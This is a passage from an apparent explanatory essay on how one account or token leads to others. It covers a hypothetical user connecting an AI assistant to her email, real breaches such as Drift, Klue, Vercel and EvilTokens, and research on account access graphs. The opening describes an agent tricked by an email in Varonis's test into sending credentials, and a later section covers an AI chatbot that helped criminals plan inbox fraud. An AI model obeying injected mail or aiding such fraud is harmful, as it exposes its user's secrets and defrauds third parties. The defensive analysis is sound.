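The agent in Varonis's credentials test had permission to read and send mail. No access check failed, because each operation was allowed. The mistake was sending that particular message to that person. Better models and instructions can make such mistakes less common, but they can't rule them out for every message a stranger might write.

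Varonis says that the fixes that worked in its tests were "architectural rather than prompt-based", but the first one it lists is a set of email safety rules in the agent's instruction file, which is a change to the prompt. The rules reduced the number of successful attacks but did not fully protect the credentials.

Its other recommendations do change what the agent can do. An agent handling a message from an unknown sender should not be able to search the company's customer database. It should need a person's approval before it sends credentials or writes to someone for the first time. These controls replace some of the model's judgements with fixed rules. For example, the model no longer has to decide whether "Dan" is really Dan if the mail system blocks all messages to new addresses until a person approves them.

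This would suit a company agent that mostly writes to colleagues better than Ruth's assistant, which may answer new people every day. Removing the secrets would protect her more. Kirk and Daly point out that agents can't expose secrets they were never given, and recommend central, secure storage for secrets and short-lived credentials. If a key is already in Ruth's inbox, she has to cancel it at the cloud provider. Even if she deletes the message, the colleague who sent it may still have a copy that another agent can read.

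## Incidents in which one account or token led to many systems

Intruders search for keys like the one in Ruth's inbox, and a key they find can give them access to another company's systems. In several incidents since 2012, someone who controlled one account or token used it to enter systems that its owner had not thought of as connected to it.

### Two early cases

In August 2012, intruders took over the accounts of Mat Honan, a technology journalist at *Wired*, because they wanted his three-letter Twitter name. Honan later wrote in the magazine that the intruders used details from his Amazon account to get Apple's telephone support staff to let them into his Apple account. His Apple email address was the recovery address for his Gmail account, which they could then use to reset his Twitter password. They also deleted his Google account and erased his phone, tablet and laptop.

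Nothing stopped the attackers before they had Honan's Twitter account. The attack exploited a mismatch between two companies' rules, since Apple accepted as proof of identity part of a card number that Amazon displayed to anyone logged in. Both companies changed their telephone procedures afterwards, and Honan thought that two-factor login at Google might have prevented the attack.

In January 2024, Microsoft disclosed that a Russian state group had been in its corporate email since late November. Microsoft said the group guessed the password of an old test account that had no second factor. The group used that account to take control of an old test OAuth application that still had broad permissions in the company's main systems. It then used those permissions to open the mailboxes of senior leaders and of security and legal staff.

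Microsoft detected the group on 12 January and cut off its access to the mailboxes. In March, the company reported that the group was using secrets from the stolen email to enter, or try to enter, other systems, including some that held source code. Cutting off access to the mailboxes had not invalidated the secrets that the group had already read there.

### The stolen Drift tokens

Salesloft, which sells software for sales teams, makes Drift, an AI chat agent that talks to visitors on a company's website. Many customers had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they keep records of their own customers, so Drift's systems held OAuth tokens that gave access to hundreds of companies' records.

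In August 2025, an intruder began using those tokens. Salesloft later traced the theft to its GitHub account, which the intruder had entered between March and June before getting into the cloud systems where Drift kept the tokens.

Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that, from 8 to 18 August, the intruder exported large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts, including user details, sales records and support cases. The intruder used valid tokens rather than exploiting a flaw in Salesforce's core platform. The report comes from Google's threat intelligence group and Mandiant, its incident response business. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected.

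Larsen and colleagues concluded that the intruder mainly wanted credentials. After exporting the data, the intruder searched it for keys to Amazon's cloud, passwords, and access tokens for Snowflake, a company that stores and analyses data. Sales software can contain cloud keys because people who ask for technical help sometimes paste them into the support case.

Write D for access to Drift's stored tokens. For one of Drift's customers, write R for its Salesforce records, K for a working key somewhere in those records, and C for the cloud account that the key opens:

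R ⇐ D, K ⇐ R and C ⇐ K, so C ⇐ D

A company that let a chat agent use its sales records may therefore have exposed its cloud servers, even though Drift never had permission to use them. Larsen and colleagues establish that the intruder looked for keys, but not how many of them worked. For most of the 700 organisations, the step from R to C is a risk they had to deal with, but it is not known to have happened.

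The first estimate of the damage was too small. On 26 August, Google's report repeated Salesloft's view that the theft affected only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce. Two days later, Google confirmed that the intruder had also stolen tokens for Drift's email connection and, on 9 August, had used them to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google then advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift or connected to it as compromised.

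The email tokens worked only for accounts that someone had specifically connected to Drift, so the intruder could not use them to open other mailboxes at the same company.

On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens for Salesforce, and Salesforce removed Drift from its app marketplace. Google cancelled the email tokens later, when it discovered they had been stolen. The cancelled tokens no longer worked, but any keys in the exported records still did. Larsen and colleagues told each customer to search its records for keys, replace them, and check whether anyone had used them.

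### Gainsight and Klue

Gainsight, whose software helps companies keep their customers, had a similar breach in November 2025. Salesforce noticed unusual activity from Gainsight's apps, cancelled their tokens and removed the apps from its marketplace. Google's analysts knew of more than 200 Salesforce accounts that might have been affected, while Gainsight's chief executive said he knew of only a handful of customers whose data had been affected.

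The extortion group ShinyHunters told reporters that it had used the Drift theft to get into Gainsight. The claim is plausible because Gainsight had been a Drift customer, but it comes from criminals who benefit from seeming capable. If it is true, the tokens stolen in the Drift theft helped the group steal more tokens from Gainsight.

Klue collects information about its customers' competitors. Its *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary* (2026) reports the security company CrowdStrike's finding that on 11 June 2026, an intruder used a stolen GitHub token to add code to the service that connects Klue to its customers' other software. The code collected the credentials for those connections, including access and refresh tokens for Salesforce.

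FINRA, the US brokerage industry's regulator, sent its member firms a *Cybersecurity Alert* that lists Salesforce, HubSpot, SharePoint, Zoom, Google Drive and Slack among the services whose tokens the intruder stole. FINRA describes the original credential as belonging to a service account, which is consistent with Klue's description if the GitHub token belonged to an account made for a program.

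The GitHub token let the intruder change code, although it gave no permission to read anyone's sales records. When Klue's systems ran that code, the code had all the access that the integration service had. If Ruth's assistant can change a project at her code host and her cloud servers run that project automatically, the assistant has the same kind of authority over her servers.

Salesforce noticed suspicious activity and warned Klue on 12 June. That morning, Klue shut down the affected part of its service, disabled the compromised GitHub tokens and replaced its OAuth credentials. In a notice dated 17 June, Salesforce (2026) told customers they could not connect through Klue's app until further notice.

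CrowdStrike found no activity by the intruder in Klue's systems after 12 June, and no evidence that the intruder accessed any Klue systems other than those related to the integration service. The intruder had already taken the data by then, and FINRA describes an extortion campaign by an attacker calling itself Icarus. CrowdStrike could not determine how the intruder first got the GitHub token, so the intrusion may have started with another account.

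eSecurity Planet's *Klue Breach Exposes Salesforce Data at Cybersecurity Firms* puts the number of affected organisations at nine or more and names ten. Several are security companies, including HackerOne, Huntress, Snyk and Tanium. Some of the ten stated that the intruder got only the data available through Klue's connection to Salesforce and did not reach their products or internal networks. They have an interest in reassuring customers, but the limit is believable, because a token for sales records does not open a company's network unless the records contain something that does.

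Thefts like these are hard to detect by watching for strange logins. Microsoft (2026) notes that the intruders copied customer records in bulk without triggering the usual sign-in warnings. The program using the token was already approved, so nobody had to log in. Klue has since banned personal GitHub tokens across the company and moved its automated work to methods such as credentials that expire on their own.

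### An AI tool connected to an employee's Google account

Vercel, which runs websites and applications for software developers, was breached in April 2026. Its bulletin supports reports that the breach began at an AI tool. According to Vercel (2026), an intruder compromised Context.ai, an outside AI tool that a Vercel employee used, and through it took over the employee's work Google account. The intruder used that account to get into the employee's Vercel account, then reached an internal environment and read customers' environment variables, the settings in which developers often store keys and database passwords.

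The Vercel incident is the closest of these to Ruth's situation. In both, a person connects a useful AI tool to an account, and the danger comes from a break-in at the company that runs the tool.

Vercel reports that Context.ai's OAuth application for Google Workspace was part of a wider compromise, but doesn't explain how this gave the intruder control of the whole Google account. A token for mail or files doesn't let its holder log in to the account, so there was probably another step in between.

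Vercel gives no total for the customers affected. It first identified "a limited subset" of customers and later a small number of further accounts. The compromise of Context.ai may have affected hundreds of users at many organisations. Vercel's investigators also found customer accounts with signs of a break-in that seemed unrelated to the April incident.

Two things limited the damage. Customers can mark a variable as "sensitive" so that nobody can read its value later, and Vercel reports the theft only of variables without that mark. The intruder also did not alter the software packages that Vercel publishes, as GitHub, Microsoft and others helped to confirm. A harmful change to those packages could have affected developers without Vercel accounts.

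Vercel told customers to replace their exposed keys before deleting a project or account. The company closed the incident on 16 October, six months after its first notice.

### Phone calls that opened single sign-on

The intruders at Drift and Klue stole tokens from a supplier. In January 2026, other groups called employees directly. The callers posed as the company's IT staff, persuaded employees to enter their single sign-on password and login code on a fake page, and registered an attacker's device as a second factor.

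In Decipher's *Google Mandiant* (2026), Mandiant explains that the groups chose their victims deliberately but probably entered services opportunistically, depending on what the employee's session could open. An intruder might get customer records from a salesperson's session or source code from an engineer's. The intruder gained the employee's effective authority, including access to applications that the employee hadn't opened for months.

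One group downloaded files from SharePoint and OneDrive, Microsoft's storage services. In at least one case, intruders used a victim's mailbox to send phishing messages to contacts at cryptocurrency companies (The Hacker News, 2026), extending the attack to other organisations through people who trusted the sender. Decipher reports that some intruders deleted the email notifying the employee of the newly registered device.

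The number of victims is uncertain. Help Net Security's *ShinyHunters flip the script on MFA in new data theft attacks* names Panera Bread, SoundCloud, Match Group and Crunchbase among the companies the callers successfully targeted. The security company Silent Push reports in its *Special Alert* that it found preparations against more than 100 organisations, but a fake login page prepared for a company does not show that the attackers got in.

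One of the January groups continued under the name BlackFile. *Welcome to BlackFile* (Larsen, McLellan and colleagues, 2026) attributes a wide extortion campaign to it. According to Larsen's *Inside BlackFile*, the group targeted dozens of organisations in North America, Australia and the UK, and used a single sign-on login to enter services including Microsoft 365, Okta, Salesforce and Zendesk.

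Ending these attacks took more than one action. Mandiant's *Guidance from the Frontlines* (2026) advises a company under attack to cancel sessions and OAuth authorisations at both the identity provider and the other services, which fits the earlier finding that a relying party's session can outlast the login. It also recommends restricting password resets and pausing new device registration until the company is secure. In the longer term, it recommends passkeys or security keys, which are harder to phish than codes and approval prompts.

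Attackers can also use stolen personal data in their next break-in. Mandiant tells help desks to reject callers who offer only an employee number, a social security number or a manager's name, because ShinyHunters has these details from earlier thefts.

*Cyber Incidents TLP WHITE* (2026), an alert from the health sector's information-sharing group, Health-ISAC, describes how attackers linked to ShinyHunters used phone calls to get into a single sign-on session at the security company ReliaQuest on 22 August 2026. They had the password, and someone had approved the login prompt. They briefly had access to the dashboard from which employees open their applications, but they could not open any applications because the company's access rules also required a trusted device.

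Let G stand for a single sign-on session, V for the use of a device that the company trusts, and X for access to an application. In the January attacks, the rule at many services was in effect X ⇐ G. ReliaQuest's rule was:

X ⇐ G ∧ V

The rule works well against a caller in another country but, like risk-based recovery, it would do much less against an AI agent running on an employee's own laptop.

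### EvilTokens and the search of stolen inboxes

EvilTokens was a criminal service that opened in February 2026 and sold access to the contents of stolen mailboxes as a business tool. It charged $1,500 to join and $500 a month. Customers used it to trick people into approving a login on the customer's device, which let the customer into the victim's Microsoft email account without the password. Greig (2026), in *Two arrested in UK after Microsoft takedown of ‘Eviltokens’ AI-chatbot for cybercriminals*, notes that this access could continue even after the victim changed the password.

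The service's AI chatbot then helped criminals work out how to exploit an inbox. It could summarise and translate messages, find conversations about payments, identify who approved the payments, and suggest whom to impersonate. According to Greig, Microsoft estimates that this work used to take criminals days or weeks and that EvilTokens did most of it within minutes.

A person often took the last step. An accounts clerk might change a supplier's bank details because the request seemed to come from a colleague or a known contact. The clerk is a confused deputy, much like the compiler in Hardy's story.

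*Microsoft and partners disrupt EvilTokens, a comprehensive cybercrime service for financial fraud* (Kapko, 2026) reports that Microsoft linked EvilTokens to more than 12,000 compromised inboxes at over 10,000 organisations. A spokesperson estimated that about 1,000 criminals had used the service. Acting on a court order of 15 September, Microsoft and its partners seized 50 websites and disabled more than 150 other domains. On 18 September, London's Metropolitan Police arrested two men and later released them on bail while the investigation continued.

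Shutting down the service took away the criminals' tools but did not necessarily cancel every login they had obtained, so the companies involved also notified potential victims. Advice to organisations included assuming that a criminal has fully searched a compromised account within minutes, and using a separate channel to check any request to change payment details.

Microsoft could link EvilTokens to only 13 complaints filed with the FBI, with losses of about $1.7 million, or roughly $130,000 each. The total is probably higher, because Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, traced about $1.1 million in payments to EvilTokens, and the service's customers are unlikely to have spent that much to steal only $1.7 million. Microsoft calls the $1.7 million figure conservative and has not estimated the full losses.

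### Why incidents do not give a rate

These cases are good evidence that the routes are real and that people use them. They also show that a chain can cross several companies, even when each company's system accepts only valid credentials. They cannot show how often a given permission leads to a takeover. For that, somebody would need:

takeover rate = grants of the permission that led to a takeover ÷ all grants of the permission

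Incident reports give an incomplete count of the cases in which a connected AI tool led to harm, and they usually don't give the total number of connections. Nobody has published how many people connected an AI tool to a work account in April 2026 without harm, so Ruth can't use the Vercel case to estimate how likely her assistant is to cause her trouble.

Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* found that identity compromise, such as a stolen login or token, underlay 83% of the compromises it examined from the second half of 2025. This figure is a share of break-ins, so it can't supply the missing rate, which is the share of identities that led to a break-in.

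For EvilTokens, Microsoft counted thirteen complaints and more than 12,000 inboxes, or about one complaint per thousand inboxes. But many victims never report a fraud, and investigators can't always connect a report to a particular service. Even a complete count would give the risk of fraud once a criminal is inside an inbox, not the risk of connecting an assistant to one.

Public incidents are also an unrepresentative sample. Mandiant warns that companies without good logs often learn of a theft only when they receive an extortion note. Thieves who demand nothing may go unnoticed, so extortion is probably overrepresented among known cases compared with spying. Failed attempts seldom get a public report as detailed as the one on ReliaQuest, which makes these attack routes look more reliable than they are.

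The totals also count different things, so they shouldn't be used to rank the incidents. Google's figure of 700 in the Drift case is for organisations that were potentially affected, Silent Push's figure of 100 is for targets, and the ten companies named in the Klue case are only those that became known.

People directed almost all of these attacks, as far as the published accounts show. Drift was an AI agent and Context.ai was an AI tool, but both mattered because they held credentials. EvilTokens used AI to read mail and plan fraud for human customers. None of the reports describes an agent that started with an ordinary permission and moved through other accounts on its own. An agent with the same session or token could take many of the same steps, but we can't estimate from these incidents how often one would.

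### Comparing the incidents

The scale of an incident depended mostly on where the chain began. Honan's intruders started with one man's accounts and harmed mainly him. The Drift intruder started with a store of tokens from many companies. If R₁ to Rₙ are the records that each of n customers had opened to Drift, the intruder's authority A included all of them:

R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ … ∪ Rₙ ⊆ A

Each customer had granted little access, and none could have seen how much they had all granted together. Ruth's assistant may present the same problem, because its maker probably stores tokens for many other users.

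Companies most often stopped intruders by cancelling credentials, but some took much longer than others. Salesforce and Klue acted within about a day of the theft at Klue. The Drift tokens worked for at least ten days, and the Russian group was in Microsoft's systems for about six weeks. Salesforce's warning was important at Klue, which suggests that a connected service may notice misuse before the company that lost the token does.

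The table lists the links in each case. "Scale" gives the published figure, whatever it counts.

| Incident | First thing controlled | Links onward | What the intruder reached | Scale | What stopped or limited it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honan, 2012 | Details from an Amazon account | Apple support, then Gmail recovery, then Twitter reset | Email, Twitter and three devices | One main victim | Nothing in time; Amazon and Apple changed their procedures later |
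| Microsoft, disclosed 2024 | Old test account | OAuth application with broad permissions | Staff mailboxes, then secrets in the mail | A small share of company mailboxes | Microsoft removed the group's mailbox access |
| Drift, 2025 | Salesloft's GitHub account | Cloud systems, then customers' OAuth tokens | Salesforce records and a few mailboxes; searched the records for keys | Over 700 organisations potentially affected | Salesloft, Salesforce and Google cancelled tokens |
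| Gainsight, 2025 | Unconfirmed; ShinyHunters pointed to the Drift theft | Gainsight's connections to Salesforce | Salesforce records | Over 200 Salesforce accounts potentially affected | Salesforce cancelled tokens |
| Phone phishing, January 2026 | An employee's single sign-on login | Applications open to that employee | Company files, records and email | Four named companies; others unknown | No single action; Mandiant advised cancelling sessions and authorisations |
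| Vercel, April 2026 | Context.ai | Employee's Google account, then Vercel account, then internal systems | Customers' unprotected environment variables | No total published | Variables marked "sensitive" limited the theft; customers had to replace exposed keys |
| Klue, June 2026 | GitHub token | Code in the integration service, then customers' OAuth tokens | Customer records in Salesforce and possibly other services | Ten named organisations | Klue replaced credentials after Salesforce's warning |
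| ReliaQuest, August 2026 | Single sign-on login | Application dashboard | No applications | One organisation | A trusted-device check |
| EvilTokens, February to September 2026 | Login to a Microsoft email account | Search of the inbox, then impersonation of trusted contacts | Email and, in some cases, payments | Over 12,000 inboxes | Microsoft seized the service's websites; police arrested two men |

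## Computing what one person's accounts give access to

Investigators worked out the chains in those incidents after the damage was done. Before she connects her assistant, Ruth wants to know which accounts it could enter. Boolean rules are enough for a single site, but to cover everything one person owns, researchers use an account access graph. This is a diagram of accounts, devices and credentials that shows which combinations give access to which others.

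The method, which dates from 2019, represents a person's accounts, devices and credentials as nodes in a graph. *I'm Surprised So Much Is Connected* (Hammann, Crabb and colleagues, 2022) restates the definition and applies it to the accounts of 20 people. An arrow from one node to another means that the first helps to open the second. To open a node, a person needs everything at the start of all the arrows of one colour pointing to it, so different colours mark alternative ways in. Formally, the graph is a set of nodes, a set of colours and a set of arrows, where each arrow is a triple of start node, end node and colour.

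For example, a phone may open with either a fingerprint or a PIN, but in both cases the person must also be holding the phone. In the notation used for password resets:

Unlocked phone ⇐ (Locked phone ∧ Fingerprint) ∨ (Locked phone ∧ PIN)

The locked phone has its own node because many phones show incoming text messages on the lock screen, so a thief may be able to read a login code without unlocking the phone. Hammann and colleagues also separate full access to a mail account from an open session, since someone with only a session may not be able to change the password. This distinction also matters for browser agents, which usually start from a session.

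### The rule for computing reach

To find out what an agent can reach, start with the set of things it already holds. Check every node outside the set, and add it if the set contains everything that at least one of its alternatives requires. Repeat with the larger set until a full pass adds nothing. If K₀ is the starting set and Kᵢ is the set after i passes, the rule is:

Kᵢ₊₁ = Kᵢ ∪ {v : at least one alternative for v requires only nodes in Kᵢ}

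The process always ends, because the graph is finite and every pass except the last adds at least one node. The order of checking doesn't affect the result, because nodes never leave the set. The process also handles loops correctly. If two mail accounts can recover each other and the agent holds neither, neither enters the set.

Jin, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *SMS Goes Nuclear*, apply the same rule to a graph that also includes personal details.

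An ordinary path-finding program, like the one in a route planner, would give wrong answers here because it assumes that each arrow is enough to get to the next node. Suppose Ruth's code host requires both a password and a code from an app. Her inbox can reset the password, and the password has an arrow to the code host, so the program would find a path from the inbox to the code host. But the assistant doesn't have the app code, so it can't get in. Leaving out every arrow that isn't enough on its own would cause the opposite error, because the program would then find no path even for someone who had both the password and the app.

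### Ruth's four accounts

Let E stand for the ability to read Ruth's email, as before, and suppose the assistant also has a browser in which to use what it reads. H is access to the code host, P its password and F its second factor. C is access to the cloud console, where Ruth manages her servers, and B is access to the bank, which requires a password Q and a registered device D. The rules are:

- Shop ⇐ E
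- P ⇐ E
- H ⇐ P ∧ F
- C ⇐ H
- B ⇐ Q ∧ D

The assistant starts with E alone. The table compares a code host that accepts only an app code as the second factor with one that also accepts an emailed code. Accepting emailed codes adds the rule F ⇐ E.

| Pass | App code only | Emailed code accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adds the shop and P | Adds the shop, P and F |
| 2 | Adds nothing | Adds the code host |
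| 3 | | Adds the cloud console |
| 4 | | Adds nothing |
| Accounts reached | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

The assistant's permission and the cloud provider's rules are the same in both columns. Whether the assistant can reach Ruth's servers depends on the code host's choice of second factor.

The assistant can't reach the bank in either case because nothing in the graph leads to Q or D. This could change if the assistant ran on the laptop registered with the bank. It might then start with D as well as E, and the bank's safety would depend on whether an email could reset the password.

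### Which nodes matter most

Ruth can use the same graph to decide what to protect first, using what Hammann and colleagues call access sets. An access set for a node is a group of nodes that is enough to open it, with no unnecessary ones. When the code host accepts only app codes, the cloud console's access sets are {C}, {H}, {P, F} and {E, F}. If the code host also accepts emailed codes, {E} is enough, so it replaces {E, F}.

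A node's centrality score measures how much of the graph depends on it. For every node in the graph, list the access sets that contain the node being scored, and count each as 1 divided by its size:

score(v) = Σ 1/|A|, over all access sets A that contain v

With app codes only, Ruth's inbox scores 4. It gets one point each for itself, the shop and P, and half a point each for the code host and the cloud console, which it can open only together with F. With emailed codes, it scores 6, because it can then open all of these and F without help. The score doesn't weight nodes by value, so a forgotten newsletter account adds as much as the cloud servers.

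Hammann and colleagues' software also looks for backdoors. An account has a backdoor for a particular attacker if that attacker can get in with the help of a recovery method but not through ordinary logins alone. Backdoors carry over to connected accounts, so if Ruth's single sign-on account has one, the services she enters through it do too.

### Scoring security and the risk of lockout

A security score rates an account without the starting point that a reach calculation needs, such as Ruth's inbox. In *Evaluating the Influence of Multi-Factor Authentication and Recovery Settings*, Büttner and Gruschka (2024) rate passwords and PINs low, text codes and authenticator apps medium, and security keys and smart cards high. If a login offers alternative methods, the account gets the lowest of their scores, because an intruder will choose the easiest. If it requires several methods together, the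 account gets the highest, because the intruder also has to overcome the hardest.

They rate a recovery email address low, so Ruth's code host scores as follows with an app code and then with an emailed one:

max(min(low, low), medium) = medium

max(min(low, low), low) = low

The inner minimum covers the two ways to supply the password, by knowing it or by resetting it through email. The method is simple, but it scores two weak proofs no better than one and doesn't account for the fact that a single phone may supply both.

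Stronger requirements for accessing an account can lock out its owner. Radomirović's *Formal Modeling with Account Access Graphs* describes takeover and lockout as opposite results of how accounts connect: intruders exploit existing links between accounts, while owners lose access when a link they need is missing.

To score lockout risk, Büttner and Gruschka replace each proof with the thing its owner needs in order to supply it, such as a phone or a good memory. In their example, a user can log in with a memorised password and a code on either a tablet or a phone. The phone is also enough to recover the account:

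(Memory ∧ (Tablet ∨ Phone)) ∨ Phone = (Memory ∧ Tablet) ∨ Phone

Each item in the shortened formula is worth 1 divided by the number of times it appears. The score takes the minimum where the user needs several items together and adds up the alternatives:

min(1, 1) + 1 = 2

The user would have to lose at least two things to lose the account, either the phone and the tablet or the phone and the memory of the password. A score of 1 means one loss could be enough.

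Büttner and Gruschka surveyed 94 Google users and 91 Apple users in January 2023, about half of them in the United States and half in Germany, and used a program to turn each person's answers into a graph. Among the Google users, 68% had a second factor turned on, compared with an estimate of at most 6.4% for 2015. Google had begun enrolling people automatically in 2021. The sample was small, but the older estimate is clearly out of date for Google accounts.

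No Google account scored high for security, and most scored low, mainly because 76 of the 94 users had a recovery email address. Two people used security keys, but their recovery settings could undo the benefit. Most Apple accounts scored medium, because an Apple device becomes a second factor automatically when its owner signs in.

The scores at Google are low partly because Büttner and Gruschka could not examine each person's recovery inbox, so they assumed the worst case for every inbox. That assumption is too harsh for an inbox that can be opened only with a passkey, but about right for one that an assistant already reads.

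Ten Google accounts and 17 Apple accounts had a lockout score of 1. The critical item was the user's main phone in all ten Google cases and 16 of the Apple cases. Büttner and Gruschka infer that the phone would also be enough to open these accounts, but this doesn't follow from the score, because a phone can be necessary without being sufficient. One of the ten Google users needed both the phone and a memorised password.

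Google added passkeys a few months after the survey, and *State of Passkey Authentication in the Wild* (2026) reports that major websites now offer them. Many passkeys sync across a person's devices through a provider such as Apple or Google. *Device-Bound vs. Synced Credentials* (2025) concludes that the security of these synced passkeys depends mainly on the provider. A current graph would therefore need a node for the person's account with that provider and arrows from it to the passkeys.

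### Access that changes over time

These graphs show what could open what, but not who is logged in at the moment. *Tactics for Account Access Graphs* (Arnaboldi, Aspinall and colleagues, 2024) adds to each node a list of the participants who currently have access to it. It also defines operations that change the graph, such as creating an account or removing someone's access.

*PyTac* (Cooper, 2024), a student project that implements the extension in software, uses the example of unlocking a phone, which requires the phone itself and either a fingerprint or a password. The owner has all three and could unlock it, while an attacker with only the password could not. The original graph would show the same arrows but couldn't distinguish the two people.

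The extension tests separately whether a participant has access to an account and whether the participant could get it. Ruth's assistant has access to her inbox and could get access to her shop. If she disconnects the assistant before it has logged in to the shop, it loses both. If it has already logged in, its session may continue, and a new calculation has to start from that session. Someone may also have changed the shop account's recovery address, which would add a new arrow to the graph.

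The order of events therefore matters here, unlike in the basic reach calculation. Arnaboldi and colleagues describe sequences of events with small programs called tactics, which can run operations in order, check a condition or try an alternative. They used tactics to analyse an attack on iPhone users' accounts and found that it would not work against the corresponding Google accounts on Android.

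Cooper proved that tactics can build any graph of this kind from an empty one, but also found an ambiguity in the language. Under the formal rules, a program gets stuck if the first option in an "either/or" step is impossible. The worked example by Arnaboldi and colleagues assumes that the program moves on to the second option, and Cooper's software works that way too. A tool that followed the formal rules strictly could stop before reaching a change that matters.

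### When personal details act as credentials

The intruders who got into Mat Honan's Apple account used details that his Amazon account displayed. A graph of only logins and recovery addresses would not include that connection.

Jin and colleagues built a graph that includes such links. Each node is a service, with a list of the proofs it accepts and the details it displays after login. They opened test accounts by hand at 201 highly ranked services and found 405 ways to authenticate. Of the mobile apps, 75% displayed the user's real name and 41% a citizen ID number, compared with 49% and 12% of the websites.

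They then calculated which services somebody could enter with a person's phone number and the ability to read text messages sent to it.

| What the person would need | Websites | Mobile apps |
|---|---|---|
| Phone number and text codes only | 74.13% | 75.56% |
| Also one other account | 9.83% | 26.47% |
| Also a chain of two accounts, each sufficient for the next step | 5.20% | 20.59% |
| Also a chain of two steps, including accounts that supply only part of the proof | 2.89% | 8.82% |
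| No route found | 4.44% | 2.22% |

Jin and colleagues explain that the percentages don't add up to 100 because one service can have several routes. That accounts for the app figures, which add up to more than 100%, but not the website figures, which add up to only 96.5%. The smaller numbers are therefore best treated as rough, but the main result is clear enough. Text messages alone were enough to open about three quarters of the services, and most of the rest could be opened through other accounts.

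These percentages are shares of all 201 services, and nobody has an account at every one. They also describe someone who starts with access to text messages, while Ruth's assistant starts with access to email. Jin and colleagues say their method would also work for emailed codes, but they did not publish percentages for them.

They recommend stronger protection for email accounts, which they found give access to most of the others. They also want every service to hide the same digits of card and identity numbers, so that nobody can piece together a full number from several accounts.

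### What people's own graphs look like

Hammann and colleagues interviewed 20 participants in early 2020, for 60 to 90 minutes each. In the first part, participants described their devices, how they stored passwords, and how they logged in to and recovered each account. The interviewer entered the answers into a program that drew the graph and searched it for backdoors. In the second part, the interviewer and participant looked at the result together.

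The graphs had between 30 and 59 nodes, although the interviewer did not try to list every account. In 14 of the 20 graphs, the most central node was a device, and eight of those devices were phones. Devices scored highly because people stay logged in on them and save passwords there. One participant's most central node was a fingerprint, which unlocked a phone, a tablet and a computer.

Seven participants had at least one loop. In three loops, two email accounts served as each other's recovery address, as in the maps that Kraus and colleagues drew. Other loops involved a password manager. One participant kept the manager's encrypted file in cloud storage and the password for the cloud storage in the manager. Opening the manager also required a separate password, which had by far the highest centrality score in the graph. A path search would have wrongly treated access to the cloud storage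 as enough to open the manager.

Of the 20 participants, all but two used text messages as a second factor or for recovery, and almost half let their phones show message previews on the lock screen. For some of them, a thief with the phone could have recovered an email account without knowing the PIN.

Every participant had an incomplete picture of how their accounts connected, and they tended to underrate their email accounts and devices. One said that "everything is almost accessible if they have your phone". In *I'm doing the best I can*, a small study of older adults who were comfortable with technology, all the participants considered their financial accounts the most important, but few said the same of the email accounts and devices that could open those financial accounts.

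The participants in Hammann and colleagues' study were mostly young, many were probably students, and they had volunteered for a security study, so the results don't show how common any pattern is among the public. But people interested in security are unlikely to know less about their accounts than everyone else, so the gaps in the participants' knowledge are probably common.

### The difficulty of knowing every link

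The accuracy of a reach calculation depends on its graph. The calculated reach may be too small if the graph lacks an arrow for a real way in, or too large if it leaves out a requirement, such as an extra check on unfamiliar devices.

Ruth can therefore trust a finding that her assistant can reach a service more than a finding that it cannot. To show that it can reach the shop, she only has to be right about the steps on one route, but to rule out the cloud console, she has to know every route there. If a colleague once emailed her a server key, the assistant can use it to control her servers even when the code host accepts only app codes. With that link, it reaches two of her four services instead of one.

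People forget links like this, and even whole accounts. Kraus and colleagues had to prompt their participants with categories such as shopping, banking and games, and some forgotten addresses turned up in the recovery settings of other accounts. Participants could no longer open 29 of the 138 accounts on the final lists.

Hammann and colleagues' graphs also left out reused passwords, because the interviewer asked about reuse only after drawing the graphs. If Ruth uses the same password at two sites, anyone who learns it from one may be able to log in to the other.

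Ruth can't discover some requirements, such as risk-based checks at login. According to *Evaluation of Real-World Risk-Based Authentication at Online Services Revisited* (2023), few services publish how their checks work, so the researchers had to infer this from test logins at Google, Amazon and Facebook. Several of their test cases rarely triggered a check. Büttner and Gruschka left such checks out of their graphs because the graphs are static, and a check that applies only on some days can't be shown as a fixed arrow.

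Software could find some of the missing links. *Automated Mining of User Account Access Graphs* (2021), a master's thesis at ETH Zurich, proposes building the graph from data a person already has, including their email archive and the copies of personal data that privacy laws oblige companies to provide on request. Old welcome messages and password resets in the email archive could reveal forgotten accounts. The thesis includes a working program, but its abstract doesn't report how many links the program finds or misses.

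*Multi-Account Dashboard for Authentication Dependency Analysis* (2022) describes a plugin for the password manager KeePass that looks for weak links between accounts and suggests improvements. Its designers also propose that each service publish its login and recovery methods in a standard format. Ruth would then not have to guess at her code host's rules, as long as the published information was accurate. Amft and colleagues found significant differences between documented and actual recovery procedures.

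Services could also check the links themselves. Buccafurri, De Angelis and colleagues (2024), in *Enforcing security policies on interacting authentication systems*, point out that a service with strict login rules can be unexpectedly weak if it sends password resets to a mail provider with lax rules, or if that provider relies on another service with lax rules. Under their proposed protocol, a service would accept a link only if the other service's rules did not weaken its own, and would check again when either set of rules changed.

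The protocol would catch a badly protected recovery inbox, but it would not help with Ruth's assistant, which doesn't have to log in to her mail.

A complete graph is also sensitive. It lists a person's accounts, the weakest way into each and the order in which one leads to another, so it would be as useful to a thief as to its owner. The researchers took privacy precautions even with partial graphs. Hammann and colleagues did not require participants to name their email providers, and stored the recordings on a device without an internet connection. Kraus and colleagues had participants cut the column of email addresses off their sheets before handing them in.

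Ruth would need the real names to act on the results. A plugin in her password manager adds less risk than a new online service, because the manager already holds most of the same information. A program that builds the graph from her mail archive has to read all her mail, so it starts with E, just as the assistant does. If the program runs on another company's server, that company becomes another node with an arrow to her inbox.

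## Computing reach across an organisation, and the limits of computing it

Ruth's graph had a few accounts and fixed rules, but her employer has thousands of accounts, and the people and programs that use them give each other new permissions every day. An administrator who lets an agent read one shared folder may want to know whether any sequence of changes the system allows could ever give the agent access to the payroll records. This is an example of the safety question, which is whether a given subject can ever obtain a given right to a given object. A subject is anything that acts, such as a user or a program, and an object is anything it can act on.

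### The access matrix

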